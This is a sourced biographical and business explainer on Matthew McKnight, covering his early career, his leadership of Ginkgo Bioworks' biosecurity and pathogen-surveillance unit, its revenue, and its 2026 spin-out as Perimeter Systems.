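# Matthew McKnight, former head of biosecurity at Ginkgo Bioworks

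## Who is Matthew McKnight, and what did he do before Ginkgo Bioworks?

Matthew (Matt) McKnight is an American biotechnology executive and former Marine Corps intelligence officer. He led the biosecurity business of Ginkgo Bioworks, a synthetic biology company in Boston, and is now founder and chief executive of a separate company, Perimeter Systems. Biosecurity means protection against harmful biological agents, whether they spread naturally, accidentally or deliberately. The subject is broad, and Imperial College London's *AI, pandemics and food security* (2026) covers viruses designed with AI, the search for threats in wastewater and the safety of the food supply. Synthetic biology is the engineering of living cells by reading, designing and writing their DNA. In Dartmouth's *Ahead of IPO, A Ginkgo Bioworks Fireside Chat*, a profile from September 2021, McKnight compared a cell to a factory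 that runs on DNA as its code, so rewriting the code can change what the cell makes. Ginkgo rewrites DNA for other companies in fields including medicine, farming, food, consumer goods, materials and energy.

The fullest source for his earlier career is the résumé that McKnight (2019) sent to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts that March, when he applied for a seat on a state commission. The figures for budgets, staff and funds are his own, given in support of that application. There are also three shorter biographies: *Matt McKnight*, from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard; a podcast note from The Political Life (2021); and a paragraph in the launch release of Perimeter (2026). The first two describe these years in nearly identical words, so both probably draw on text that he or Ginkgo supplied, and their agreement with the résumé is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

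These are the posts and degrees he listed, with his dates:

| Years | Organisation | Post or degree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998–2001 | Phillips Exeter Academy | Secondary school |
| 2001–2005 | Dartmouth College | BA in history, minor in government |
| 2005–2019 | US Marine Corps | Intelligence officer |
| "2006 & 2014" | US Department of State | Counterterrorism analyst and adviser |
| 2009–2012 | Harvard University | Master's degrees in business and public policy |
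| 2010–2011 | Palantir Technologies | Business development adviser |
| 2011–2018 | IndUS Growth Partners | Partner and head of strategy |
| 2014–2018 | Decision Resources Group | President |

His roles overlapped a good deal, which explains most of the disagreements among the sources. In 2011 alone he was, on paper, a Harvard student, a Marine officer, an adviser at the State Department and at Palantir, and a partner in an investment firm.

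### Dartmouth and the Marine Corps

McKnight went from Exeter, a boarding school in New Hampshire, to Dartmouth College, also in New Hampshire. He arrived in September 2001, the month of the attacks on New York and Washington, and twenty years later he spoke to Dartmouth about how that moment had shaped him. He was president of the college's World Affairs Council and attended the Marine Corps' Officer Candidate School during a college summer. When he graduated cum laude in 2005, he could become a consultant or deploy to Iraq. He chose Iraq, out of what he called idealism and a feeling that the country had already given him a great deal.

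McKnight was an intelligence officer in Al Anbar, the large province west of Baghdad that was then a centre of the insurgency. He collected and interpreted information about the enemy for the commanders who planned operations. By his own count, he provided over 300 "analytical packages" for surge operations from 2007 to 2009, when the United States sent extra troops to Iraq. He also reported that he ranked second of 270 students on a six-month leadership course for new officers. He did not give his rank or unit, or explain what an analytical package contained.

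It is less clear when he left. Dartmouth says he was "decommissioned" in 2009, but McKnight dated his service from 2005 to 2019 and put it at "fifteen total years". Both can be roughly true if he left active duty in 2009 and stayed in the reserve, where officers keep their commission and may train part-time. His wording suggests this, since he wrote of "total" years and specified that he deployed "as Active Duty officer", an odd detail to add if all his service had been active. He was also a student from 2009 and an investor from 2011, which leaves no room for a full-time military post.

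However, he never used the word "reserve", and no record of a reserve unit or a discharge date has surfaced. The end date looks deliberate, because the résumé he filed in March 2019 lists his Ginkgo job as continuing to the present but his military service as ending in 2019. He apparently regarded his service as over, or nearly over, by then. His total of fifteen years is slightly high, since 2005 to 2019 comes to fifteen only if he counted both end years in full or included his training before graduation. The best reading is that he served about four years on active duty and then up to ten in the reserve, but a second source supports only the active duty.

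### The State Department, Harvard and Palantir

McKnight worked at the State Department in the Office of the Coordinator for Counterterrorism, which handled the department's work against terrorist groups abroad. By his own account, he was an analyst there in 2006 and adviser to the deputy coordinator for operations from 2010 to 2014. He headed the same entry "2006 & 2014", which is probably a slip for "2006 and 2010–2014".

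This is still puzzling, because in 2006 he was a serving Marine officer, and from 2010 to 2014 he was first a student and then an investor. The advisory role, at least, must have been part-time or occasional. The tasks he listed would fit that. He supported crisis-response exercises at the US embassies in Guyana and Malawi, contributed analysis to the unit that works on formal terrorist designations, and represented the United States at a regional conference in Amman, Jordan, on biometrics, the technology that identifies people by fingerprints, faces and other bodily traits. The Belfer Center, The Political Life and Perimeter all leave the State Department out of their biographies, so the résumé is the only source for this part of his career.

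He studied at Harvard from 2009 to 2012, earning a master's in business administration from the business school and a master's in public policy from the Kennedy School of Government. Dartmouth's profile puts the policy degree first and the business degree "later", but the Belfer Center describes a joint programme of the two schools. The single three-year span on his résumé supports the Belfer Center's version, since each degree normally takes two years on its own.

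McKnight held a Zuckerman Fellowship at the Kennedy School's Center for Public Leadership in 2009–2010. Moises Navas, another former Marine who held the fellowship fifteen years later, describes it as a programme for people from medicine, law and business. It gives them financial support for one year of graduate study, along with leadership training and mentors. McKnight also listed an Alfred K. Priest fellowship for 2010–2012 under his Dartmouth entry, although he was at Harvard by then. At the business school, he co-chaired outreach for a conference on the Middle East and North Africa.

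McKnight advised Palantir Technologies in 2010 and 2011, while he was still a student. Palantir sells software that brings an organisation's scattered data together so that analysts can search and compare it. McKnight wrote that he designed and carried out strategies for entering new markets, including the Marine Corps, where he worked on Palantir's first deployment, and the energy industry, where he made the initial approaches for a commercial deployment worth about $5 million. The Belfer Center and The Political Life describe the job more modestly as "supporting business development". That may be the safer description, since he advised Palantir for about a year while also taking two degrees.

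### IndUS Growth Partners

His longest civilian post before Ginkgo was at IndUS Growth Partners. *IndUs Growth Partners*, an entry in Preqin's database of investment firms, describes it as a Boston private equity firm established in 2010 and affiliated with the Piramal Group, a Mumbai conglomerate. Private equity firms buy companies, or large stakes in them, and try to make them worth more. IndUS preferred majority stakes in established businesses, especially ones that could expand in India.

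McKnight described the same business as a $2 billion growth equity fund, based in India, that looked for acquisitions in the United States and Europe. No other source gives the $2 billion figure. Preqin classes IndUS as a corporate captive, a firm that invests for its parent company, so the sum may have been money that Piramal set aside for acquisitions rather than a fund that IndUS raised from outside investors.

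By his account, he developed and carried out the investment strategy, and made more than 30 trips to South, East and Southeast Asia, where he built up contacts among business and government leaders. He also dealt with the American authorities whose consent or oversight a foreign buyer may need, including the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. He handled compliance with the State Department's export rules for military technology and with the procedures of the Defense Security Service, which supervised contractors that held classified information. This work, which he labelled "National Security Investment Experience", is the clearest link in the résumé between his military years and his business career.

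He wrote that he led three acquisitions, but did not name the companies. They were a healthcare analytics provider in Europe, an American research firm focused on hospitals, and an American data science firm that served the pharmaceutical industry. Three purchases within the Piramal Group fit:

- **Abacus International**, a British company. Citeline's *Abacus acquisition to boost Piramal’s market access capabilities* reported that Piramal bought it just over six months after buying Decision Resources Group.
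- **Relay Technology Management**, a life sciences data company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Decision Resources Group bought in January 2014, according to Daily Research News Online's *DRG Buys Life Sciences Analytics Firm* (2014).
- **Healthcare Business Insights**, which supplied research and training to more than 1,400 American hospitals. Daily Research News Online's *Decision Resources Buys Healthcare Business Insights* (2015) covered that purchase in May 2015.

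The two American companies match his descriptions closely. Abacus matches less closely because MrWeb, a market research news site, called it a health economics consultant, but it is the only European company among the acquisitions those reports describe. If the matches are right, he was working on Piramal's healthcare information business before he became president of Decision Resources Group, and two of the three deals were made through that company.

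Dartmouth's profile says he worked "as a consultant for seven years" before Ginkgo. He spent exactly seven years at IndUS, but "consultant" is wrong, or at best imprecise, because he was a partner in a private equity firm and led acquisitions. The Belfer Center's biography and the podcast's both call him an investor. The writer at Dartmouth may have been thinking of Decision Resources Group, which did sell consulting.

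### Decision Resources Group

Decision Resources Group, or DRG, sold data, research and advice to healthcare companies. Piramal bought it from Providence Equity Partners, according to Research Live's *Piramal Healthcare to acquire Decision Resources for $635m*, which also reported that DRG, based in Burlington, Massachusetts, expected revenue of $160 million for 2012. Piramal Enterprises, in its annual report for 2015–16, counted most of the 50 largest pharmaceutical companies among DRG's clients. They used its products to decide where to invest and where to hold down costs at each stage of a drug's life. Three quarters of DRG's revenue recurred from year to year. During that financial year DRG also began selling to hospitals and insurers and opened offices in Bengaluru and Gurugram with more than 160 new staff.

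McKnight wrote that as president of DRG from 2014 to 2018, he led all of its internal operations and its outside investments, with responsibility for an operating budget of $150 million, a capital budget of $10 million, and over 1,000 employees in 14 offices. These figures are about right for DRG as a whole, though they don't show how much of it he personally ran. In January 2016, MrWeb reported that the company had more than 900 employees in 14 offices, and a company release from later that year, PR Newswire's *Decision Resources Group Leads Series B Investment in Context Matters*, gave more than 1,000 employees in 17. An operating budget of $150 million is also about what one would expect at a company that had $160 million of revenue in 2012 and made several acquisitions afterward.

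McKnight was not DRG's top executive. Peter Hoenigsberg was chief executive when Piramal agreed to buy the company, and by July 2016 Jonathan Sandler had recently taken the job, according to Daily Research News Online's *Decision Resources Launches 'Ask DRG' App* (2016). McKnight could still have been president, as a president often runs operations under a chief executive. All three short biographies call him "President and COO", but it is less clear when he was COO. He did not claim that title in 2019, and Daily Research News Online's *DRG Grows Senior Team* (2018) quoted Chris O'Brien as chief operating officer in January 2018. McKnight may have held both titles at first and later passed the COO title on, or O'Brien may have succeeded him as he left.

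Perimeter credits him with seven years as president and chief operating officer of DRG, but his résumé lists four. Seven years would put his start at about 2011, when he was still at Harvard and Piramal did not yet own DRG. The Belfer Center lists seven years as an investor at IndUS, "where he was also" president and chief operating officer of DRG. Perimeter's release does not mention IndUS, and it probably combines the length of the IndUS job with the DRG title. Four years, from 2014 to 2018, is the better figure.

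No independent report naming McKnight at DRG has been found, even though the trade press covered the company closely enough to announce the appointment of a vice president. The evidence for the post is thin, consisting of his own résumé and biographies that seem to derive from him, but there is no particular reason to doubt him. He gave the title in a filing to a state government within about a year of leaving, when former colleagues could easily have contradicted it, and his figures agree with what DRG published about itself.

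Piramal agreed to sell DRG in January 2020, when McKnight was already at Ginkgo. Clarivate, another data and analytics company, agreed to pay $950 million, up to $50 million of it in shares, according to Ropes & Gray's *Evercore as Financial Advisor to Clarivate Analytics in its Acquisition* (2020). That was $315 million more than Piramal had agreed to pay in 2012, without subtracting the cost of the companies DRG bought in between.

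## How did he join Ginkgo and come to lead its biosecurity unit?

McKnight became interested in Ginkgo around 2015 and started working there in 2018. Dartmouth reported that a mutual connection introduced him to the co-founders, and he knew they wanted a chief commercial officer. His degree was in history, and he said that to get the job he "had to learn everything about synthetic biology", which he did largely by listening to people who knew the field. Dartmouth did not date his first meeting with the co-founders, so he may have spent the years before he joined pursuing a job there or just following the company while he was at DRG.

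### Chief commercial officer

Ginkgo told investors that it charges fees for engineering customers' cells and may also receive royalties, shares in the customer, or payments when a product reaches a milestone (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2023). As chief commercial officer, McKnight presumably found customers and agreed terms with them, but no detailed description of his duties has surfaced. He told Dartmouth that his team worked closely with entrepreneurs, scientists and companies, and that Ginkgo was "agnostic to application", so a farming project was as welcome as a medical one.

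The business grew quickly while he held the post. Ginkgo Bioworks (2022) reported 31 new customer projects for 2021, 72% more than the year before, and revenue from cell engineering rose from $59 million to $113 million. These totals don't show how much of the growth was due to him.

Ginkgo joined the New York Stock Exchange in September 2021 by merging with Soaring Eagle, a special purpose acquisition company (a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private business to merge with). The deal valued Ginkgo at more than $17 billion and brought in about $1.5 billion in cash, after some of Soaring Eagle's investors took back $867 million. McKnight planned to be on Wall Street for the first day of trading.

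McKnight remained chief commercial officer after the listing, but he was already speaking for Ginkgo on biosecurity. In November 2021, the Victorian Government's *Ginkgo To Help Victoria Grow mRNA Vaccine Capabilities* announced that the company would open an office in Melbourne and quoted him on the chance to bring Ginkgo's "biosecurity and vaccine expertise" to Australia.

### From COVID-19 tests to pathogen monitoring

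Ginkgo had worked on biosecurity before the pandemic. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Synthetic Biology Behemoth Aims to Police Its Own Industry*, it won contracts worth up to $64 million, backed by a US intelligence research agency and the Department of Defense, for projects such as software that flags dangerous DNA orders and detects signs of engineering in DNA samples.

COVID-19 turned this research interest into a large service business. Ginkgo launched Concentric in 2020 to test people at workplaces and schools. Much of the school work was pooled testing, in which a laboratory tests several people's samples together, which costs far less per person. By March 2022 Concentric had tested more than 7.2 million samples and was serving over 280,000 people a week, with help from partner laboratories. Ginkgo also bought Project Beacon, a Boston organisation that worked to make COVID-19 tests cheaper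 and easier to get.

Demand for such tests was unlikely to last, and Ginkgo began to move toward biosurveillance, the regular sampling and testing that detects pathogens early. In June 2022, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Concentric by Ginkgo crosses 10 million samples tested* (2022) announced new tests for monkeypox and for several pathogens at once, along with pilots to detect pathogens in air and wastewater. Two months later, Ginkgo bought data sets and epidemic modelling software from Baktus, a public benefit corporation (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2022). The company aimed to tell health departments what was circulating and what might come next, whereas school testing had only identified current infections.

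### How the airport programme works

The best documented of these services is the Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance program of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It began in 2021, with Concentric and XpresCheck, a company that ran airport spas before it turned to COVID-19 testing, as the CDC's partners. The early version, which looked only for the virus that causes COVID-19, worked like this:

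1. XpresCheck staff met passengers from selected international flights after customs and asked them for a nasal swab, as Time described. Taking part was voluntary, and the samples were anonymous.
2. The partners grouped the swabs into pools of 5 to 25 and sent them to a laboratory. CDC's *Traveler-based SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Overview* assigns this step to the first day.
3. On the second day the laboratory tested the pools with PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect.
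4. The laboratory then sequenced every positive sample, which means that it read the virus's genetic code to find out which variant it was. Selected samples went on to the CDC for closer study of the virus.
5. The CDC combined the results and published them. It now updates its figures every Friday, according to CDC's *Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance Data*.

The CDC wants to know which variants are arriving and from where, so it matters little that a positive pool does not identify the infected passenger, as a medical test would need to.

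The programme also samples wastewater from arriving aircraft. Workers take it from a single plane or from a triturator, a facility that collects waste from many planes. CDC excludes waste from the terminals, which would include waste from people who had not just flown. A laboratory then runs digital PCR, which splits the sample into many tiny reactions and counts the positive ones, and sequences selected positive samples. Wastewater sampling needs no volunteers, so it can cover passengers who would refuse a swab, but a sample from a triturator can't be traced to one flight.

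Ginkgo credits the programme with the first US detections of BA.2 and BA.3, two branches of the Omicron variant. The CDC started with four airports and had seven by the end of 2022. It added swabbing at Miami and Chicago O'Hare in spring 2024, as CDC (2024) announced. By then it had tried testing the swabs for influenza and RSV, another common respiratory virus, and Ginkgo Biosecurity's *Working to Expand the CDC Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance Program* described a plan to cover more than 30 viruses, bacteria and markers of antibiotic resistance. Dark Daily (2026) reported in February 2026 that more than one million people had volunteered.

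### When he became general manager

No announcement of McKnight's appointment as general manager has surfaced. He was still chief commercial officer in the Victorian announcement of 16 November 2021, but by 24 June 2022 Ginkgo was calling him "General Manager for Biosecurity" in its release about the ten million samples.

His biographies suggest the later part of that gap. *Matthew McKnight* from GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, and *Matthew McKnight* from the Milken Institute, a think tank, both list four years as chief commercial officer, so he would have held the post from 2018 to 2022. The two texts are identical, so they count as one piece of evidence. He most likely changed roles in the first half of 2022, though the last weeks of 2021 would also fit.

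### Did he create the unit?

In its launch release, Perimeter stated that McKnight "created and served as General Manager of Ginkgo Biosecurity". His role as general manager is well documented, but the claim that he created the unit is doubtful, because it had been running for more than a year before he took charge, and the sources from that period credit other people.

The clearest of them is a biography of Patrick Boyle that the National Academies published for a workshop in May 2021. Boyle was Ginkgo's head of codebase, in charge of its library of reusable genetic parts and engineered strains. He also coordinated the company's COVID-19 programmes, which included a $25 million commitment to technical partnerships and launched Concentric.

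A month earlier, Ginkgo Bioworks (2021) had announced that Dylan George, a former White House adviser on biological threats, would join Concentric as vice president of business development. It listed the other "key principals" of its biosecurity team:

- Thomas Bostick, a lieutenant general who had commanded the US Army Corps of Engineers
- Renee Wegrzyn, a former programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency
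- Boyle himself
- Ryan Morhard, Ginkgo's director of policy and partnership

McKnight was not on the list, although he was the company's chief commercial officer and George's job was a commercial one. When Wegrzyn left in 2022 for ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, Ginkgo Bioworks wrote that she had built its innovation pipeline for biosecurity since August 2020, and McKnight said her work had "shaped the emerging biosecurity industry".

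McKnight may still have been involved in the early unit. The April release listed only a selection of names for publicity, and a chief commercial officer may well have helped sell testing contracts. He may also have been the first general manager, since neither the release nor Boyle's biography mentions one. If "Ginkgo Biosecurity" means only the later unit, with its new name and emphasis on monitoring, he has a fair claim to have shaped it. But Concentric already had annual revenue of $201 million, or very nearly that, when he took over, so it is more accurate to say that he expanded and redirected a business that Boyle and others had started.

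### What the unit did under McKnight

In a May 2023 interview, World Climate Summit's *Exploring the Ways of Biotechnology to Enable Global Resilience* (2023), McKnight said that Ginkgo had offered testing at over 5,500 sites in the United States and would now concentrate on helping governments and regional bodies abroad prepare for outbreaks. By the end of 2022, Ginkgo already had partnerships in seven countries, including Qatar, Rwanda and Ukraine, and with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention.

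In Rwanda, Ginkgo divided the work with a local partner. According to the Ministry of Health's *Rwanda, US biotech firm partner to promote global health security*, the Rwanda Biomedical Center would support the collection, testing and sequencing of samples for a monitoring programme at Kigali's airport, while Ginkgo would supply materials, training, logistics, a data platform and help analysing the sequences. Ginkgo went further in Qatar, where it planned a regional centre for analysing samples and data with the free zones authority and an investment firm.

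In February 2024, Ginkgo Bioworks (2024) counted 14 countries and 10 airports in the network. That count included pilots and memoranda of understanding, which are usually non-binding, so probably fewer than 14 countries had a running programme.

Wastewater was a large part of the work abroad. In an undated release that still used the name Concentric, Ginkgo and Ceres Nanosciences announced a partnership to equip laboratories in countries where Ginkgo had programmes. Ceres makes Nanotrap, a technology for detecting pathogens in wastewater. Its methods had already proved useful on aircraft wastewater in a study with Concentric, XpresCheck and Louisiana State University. The laboratories received materials for a standard wastewater test, on-site training, and software and sequencing tools. By then the companies had set up laboratories in the Middle East and Africa, but they did not say how many.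 McKnight called the result a "global biological radar", a phrase he would use often.

Concentric became Ginkgo Biosecurity in April 2024, although a headline in Ginkgo's list of press releases had used the new name on 27 February. Ginkgo Biosecurity (2024) explained that the unit had outgrown detection and sequencing and would also help to respond to outbreaks and develop countermeasures. McKnight insisted that the renaming was "not a cosmetic change" because the gravest threats called for expertise "fully integrated within the Ginkgo platform", meaning the company's cell engineering, genetic data and AI. Within two years, however, Ginkgo described biosecurity as "non-core" and agreed to sell it.

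The most ambitious project of the later period was RANGER, a European effort to develop a sequencing device for hospitals. MedTech Spectrum's *Ginkgo Bioworks Secures €24M EU Grant to Develop Rapid Next-Gen Sequencing* reported that Ginkgo and its partners could receive up to €24 million for it over four years. The device would use metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without first choosing a pathogen to look for. A PCR test detects only the pathogens it was designed to detect, while this method could in principle identify a new or engineered respiratory virus. McKnight said that doctors should get an answer in about six hours instead of days.

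Under the three-phase plan, Ginkgo and four technology partners first combine existing tools into one benchtop machine, then hospitals in Belgium, Sweden and Estonia run clinical trials, and finally Ginkgo seeks EU certification. The European Commission has an option to buy 200 devices at a preferential price. "Grant" in the headline seems wrong, because the text describes a tender with an EU agency as the contracting authority. The €24 million is a ceiling for the whole consortium, so it doesn't show how much McKnight's unit would receive.

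By 2025 Ginkgo Biosecurity reported more than 15.3 million samples since its start, along with 45 collection points and 11 airports, four of them outside the United States. It had also begun to sequence the H5N1 bird flu virus from pooled milk samples that the dairy industry already collected for food safety. The unit claimed over 24,000 pathogen genomes in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Ginkgo's claim of more than 35,000 viral genomes in June 2022. The company may have changed its definition, for example by dropping incomplete genomes, but it did not explain the difference.

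### Revenue

GBH and the Milken Institute both describe the unit as "Ginkgo's new $200M business unit". The figure matches its revenue for 2021, the last full year before McKnight is likely to have taken over. Ginkgo's annual results show what happened next:

| Year | Biosecurity revenue | Change on previous year | Share of Ginkgo's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $201 million | up from $17 million | 64% |
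| 2022 | $334 million | +66% | 70% |
| 2023 | $108 million | −68% | 43% |
| 2024 | $53 million | −51% | 23% |
| 2025 | $37 million | −30% | 22% |

The figure in the biographies was therefore about right for 2021, too low for 2022, and badly out of date from 2023. The version that accompanied his May 2023 interview left it out. The original releases are the better source for checking these numbers because, since the sale of the unit in April 2026, Ginkgo has been removing biosecurity revenue from its past results too, according to index.vn's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

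Revenue fell mainly because American schools stopped buying COVID-19 tests. The drop is sharper in the quarterly figures than in the annual totals, from $114 million at the end of 2021 to $45 million a year later and $8 million a year after that. Ginkgo blamed the decline on school testing in both years, and had expected it. In March 2022, when sales were still booming, it called biosecurity an "uncertain business". Revenue slightly exceeded its forecasts of at least $100 million for 2023 and at least $50 million for 2024.

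The end of school testing does not explain the 2025 decline as well. Ginkgo had expected nearly half of its 2023 biosecurity revenue, or a little under $50 million on its minimum forecast, to come from newer, more recurring work such as federal and international monitoring contracts. Revenue of $53 million in 2024 suggests that this work roughly held steady after school testing ended, but it then shrank, even though McKnight's strategy depended on its growth. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) gave no specific reason for the drop to $37 million, though it warned investors in general terms that demand for monitoring and government budgets were uncertain.

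Profitability also fell. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, was 50% in 2023. Ginkgo reported 23% for 2025, but the revenue and costs in the same release work out to about 16%. McKnight had built a monitoring network with customers on several continents, but in 2025 it earned about a ninth of what the unit had made at its peak.

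## How did the unit become Perimeter, and what is his position now?

Ginkgo sold its biosecurity business in spring 2026, and McKnight moved with it. He is now founder and chief executive of Perimeter Systems, the private company that owns the business.

On 26 February, Ginkgo signed a stock purchase agreement to sell the unit to Tower Biosecurity, Inc. and announced the deal alongside its annual results. The main terms are in Ginkgo Bioworks' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that listed American companies must file after a major event. The deal closed on 3 April. Four days later, Perimeter announced its launch from Boston and Washington, with McKnight in charge and $60 million in new capital.

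Tower and Perimeter are the same company. Ginkgo Bioworks called the buyer "Tower Biosecurity, Inc. also known as Perimeter Systems, Inc." in a second notice, its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* of 7 April 2026. The investors probably set up Tower to make the purchase, but it isn't clear who incorporated it.

### What Ginkgo sold and what it kept

Ginkgo handed over all of its equity in Ginkgo Biosecurity, LLC, the subsidiary that held substantially all of its biosecurity operations. The airport programme and the European sequencing project presumably moved too. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for January to March, lists the assets held for sale at $3.2 million, of which only $0.3 million was property and equipment.

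Ginkgo took payment in Perimeter shares rather than cash. It received common stock equal to about 20% of Perimeter "on a fully diluted basis", which includes the shares that would be created if holders exercised all options and converted all convertible securities. The same stake was about 44% of the common stock that existed at closing, so existing common stock made up only about 45% of the fully diluted total. The rest is probably preferred shares for the new investors and stock options for staff, though Ginkgo did not give a breakdown.

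Ginkgo accounts for the stake by the equity method, so it adds a share of Perimeter's profit or loss to its own results. Companies use this method when they have significant influence over another business but do not control it. Ginkgo said in May that it had no plans to sell the stake.

Ginkgo also agreed to provide Perimeter with IT, human resources, finance, accounting and some scientific services, and expected to stop providing these services within 12 months. Perimeter can pay to use several of Ginkgo's facilities for at least 12 months. It may therefore depend on its former parent for some basic functions until about April 2027.

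The $60 million went to Perimeter, not to Ginkgo. Kanders & Company, the investment firm of Warren Kanders, led the round. Kanders stressed his experience of building defence and security businesses. The other investors that Perimeter named were SCS Financial, Goldcrest Capital, Four Cities Capital and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF), a venture fund for start-ups that work on AI safety. Perimeter did not publish how much each invested. It listed the convergence of AI and biotechnology first among the reasons why biological risk is growing, which would explain SAIF's interest.

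### Why Ginkgo sold

Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's co-founder and chief executive, said when the sale was announced that private investors had become more interested in defence technology, so the unit could raise more money and grow faster outside Ginkgo. Ginkgo would still benefit from any growth as a shareholder. He also said Ginkgo wanted to spend its own cash on autonomous laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments that scientists or AI models order. Ginkgo was expanding its laboratory in Boston and had won a $47 million contract to build one for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

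The first reason held up at least in that the investors did provide their $60 million. The second needs qualifying, because biosecurity was a small part of Ginkgo's spending. According to Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), its operations used $91.8 million of cash in the first half of 2025, and the biosecurity business accounted for $10.5 million of that, or about 11%. Selling the unit could not reduce the total much. But expanding it would have cost far more than keeping it going, and $60 million was about 14% of the cash and securities that Ginkgo held at the end of 2025. Ginkgo Bioworks told its shareholders that it had used up $171 million that year, so it had good reason to let outside investors pay for the expansion.

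McKnight's new company began with customers and working programmes, but its business was still shrinking. In the first three months of 2026, its last full quarter under Ginkgo, the business had revenue of $6.2 million, 38% less than a year earlier, and lost $6.5 million.

### What Perimeter sells

Perimeter sells biosurveillance and related analysis, much as the Ginkgo unit did in its later years. The most detailed description of the company is *Perimeter Knightworks*, a member profile from the Medical Technology Enterprise Consortium (MTEC), which connects companies with US military medical research. The profile lists 51 to 250 employees. It does not explain the name "Knightworks", which does not appear in Perimeter's launch release.

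The main product is BioThreat Radar, a network of sampling sites and the laboratories, software and experts needed to interpret the samples. The sites can be airports, hospitals, military bases, farms or wastewater systems. Software called Canopy works with a laboratory's existing equipment. It registers each sample, tracks who has handled it, checks the quality of the work, and combines the test results with data from other sources. Analysts can then compare a new result with what is normal for that place and decide whether it is a warning or background.

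Customers can combine this with three data feeds:

- reports of disease events gathered from health agencies, the news media and unofficial sources
- a list of active outbreaks, with cases, deaths and a threat score that changes over time
- estimates of the relative risk that infected passengers are arriving at or leaving from particular airports

Perimeter also helps laboratories at home and abroad run such programmes, with the aim that local teams eventually work independently. It assesses their equipment and staff, transfers test methods and trains people. Its analysts can model how a disease might spread and screen genetic sequences for signs of engineering.

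At its launch, Perimeter claimed active programmes with US government customers, including national security agencies, and in more than 10 countries. It said it already worked at international airports, transit hubs and municipal wastewater systems, and in conflict zones. These claims are plausible given the network it took over, but they are hard to check because it did not name the agencies or countries. Ginkgo had counted 14 countries two years earlier. Perimeter may have lost some programmes since then, or may have left out the pilots and non-binding agreements that Ginkgo included. Perimeter also called itself the "leading scaled player" in biosecurity, a marketing claim it made without comparing itself with competitors.

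New government money may become available. Exiger's *The Defense Tech Unicorn Tracking Biological Threats*, a 2026 podcast page, mentions a proposal in the 2026 US budget to spend $52 million on a "BioThreat Radar Detection System" at the CDC. It also describes State Department programmes that use former foreign aid funds for biosurveillance abroad. Perimeter is an obvious candidate for the CDC work because its main product has almost the same name, but Exiger did not report that the company had won any of this money.

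### What it has done since the launch

Perimeter's main new venture to date is a hospital programme. On 18 August 2026, Perimeter and Culturewell, a company that tests hospital surfaces for germs, began to offer a joint service against healthcare-associated infections, which patients catch while being treated for something else (Perimeter, 2026). Some of these infections come from the hospital building. The companies cited 2018 research by Cohen, Liu and colleagues for the claim that patients are up to six times more likely to catch an infection if the room's previous occupant carried it.

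Culturewell's staff take samples from surfaces and send them to the company's own laboratory, which can tell hospitals in as little as 18 hours which rooms and units have a problem. Perimeter samples wastewater from the hospital's plumbing and uses metagenomic sequencing, the method planned for the RANGER device, to track pathogens and antibiotic resistance genes in individual wards and across the building. It then compares the local results with its data on outbreaks elsewhere, which McKnight argued makes them useful as an early warning.

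The two methods complement each other fairly well. A swab can locate a germ on a particular bed rail but covers only the surfaces somebody thought to test, while wastewater testing covers many patients at once but can't show which room to clean. The companies are offering the combined service, but they did not name a hospital that had signed up, publish a price, or report a trial in which it reduced infections. There is no published evidence yet that it works better than either method alone.

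The programme could give Perimeter a second source of income if enough hospitals buy. Ginkgo described the business it sold as one that served government customers, and it had warned investors that government budgets were uncertain.

Perimeter does not publish its accounts, but Ginkgo's give a rough idea of its early losses. Ginkgo Bioworks recorded a $4.7 million loss on its equity-method investment for April to June 2026. Ginkgo holds 44% of Perimeter's common stock, so if it recorded the same share of Perimeter's loss, Perimeter lost about $11 million in its first three months. Ginkgo did not explain its calculation, so this is only a rough guess. It would be more than the unit lost in its last quarter at Ginkgo, as one would expect from a company that has just raised money to expand.

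No later contract award, funding round or change of leadership was publicly known by early December 2026, though a private company might not announce them. McKnight was still chief executive in August, when he spoke for Perimeter about the hospital programme, and MTEC's undated profile gives him the same title.

### Is he Perimeter's founder?

Perimeter and Exiger both call McKnight the founder. The title is reasonable for the company, because Perimeter Systems is a new legal entity with new owners and he has led it since its public launch. It fits the business less well, since that had existed for about six years and already had its customers, methods and revenue.

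The investors' lawyers gave a different account. Crowell & Moring (2026), which represented Kanders & Company, described a "carveout transaction" in which Kanders acquired Ginkgo's biosecurity business, and called Perimeter "the resulting company". The firm did not mention McKnight. Ginkgo did not mention him either in its announcement of the sale or in its two notices, where the parties are all companies. Such documents often leave out managers, so the omission is only weak evidence against him, but the only sources for his title are Perimeter itself and a podcast page promoting his appearance.

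Ownership would help settle the question, because founders usually hold a substantial block of common stock. By Ginkgo's figures, other holders owned 56% of the common stock at closing, or about a quarter of the fully diluted company. McKnight could own some of it, but his stake is not public. "Founding chief executive" would be the most accurate description, because it credits him with launching the company without suggesting that he started the business from nothing.

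### Is Perimeter a unicorn?

Exiger, which sells software for managing supply-chain risks, called Perimeter a unicorn (a private start-up worth at least $1 billion) in the title of its podcast episode and in its introduction of McKnight. It gave no valuation or source.

Ginkgo's accounts suggest a much lower figure. On 30 June 2026, Ginkgo carried its equity-method investments at $7.6 million, after the $4.7 million loss. It did not name Perimeter on that line, but it had valued its other equity-method investments at zero in March, so the $7.6 million is almost certainly its stake in Perimeter. Before the loss, the stake would have stood at about $12.3 million. A company normally records shares received for a business at their estimated fair value, so this should be close to what Ginkgo thought 20% of Perimeter was worth in April.

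Scaling that up gives about $61 million for the whole company. This is probably too low, because new investors often receive preferred shares, which pay out before common stock if the company is sold and so tend to be worth more. But preferred shares can't plausibly explain a gap of more than $900 million. At a valuation of $1 billion, Ginkgo's stake would be worth about $200 million, or a fifth of its total assets.

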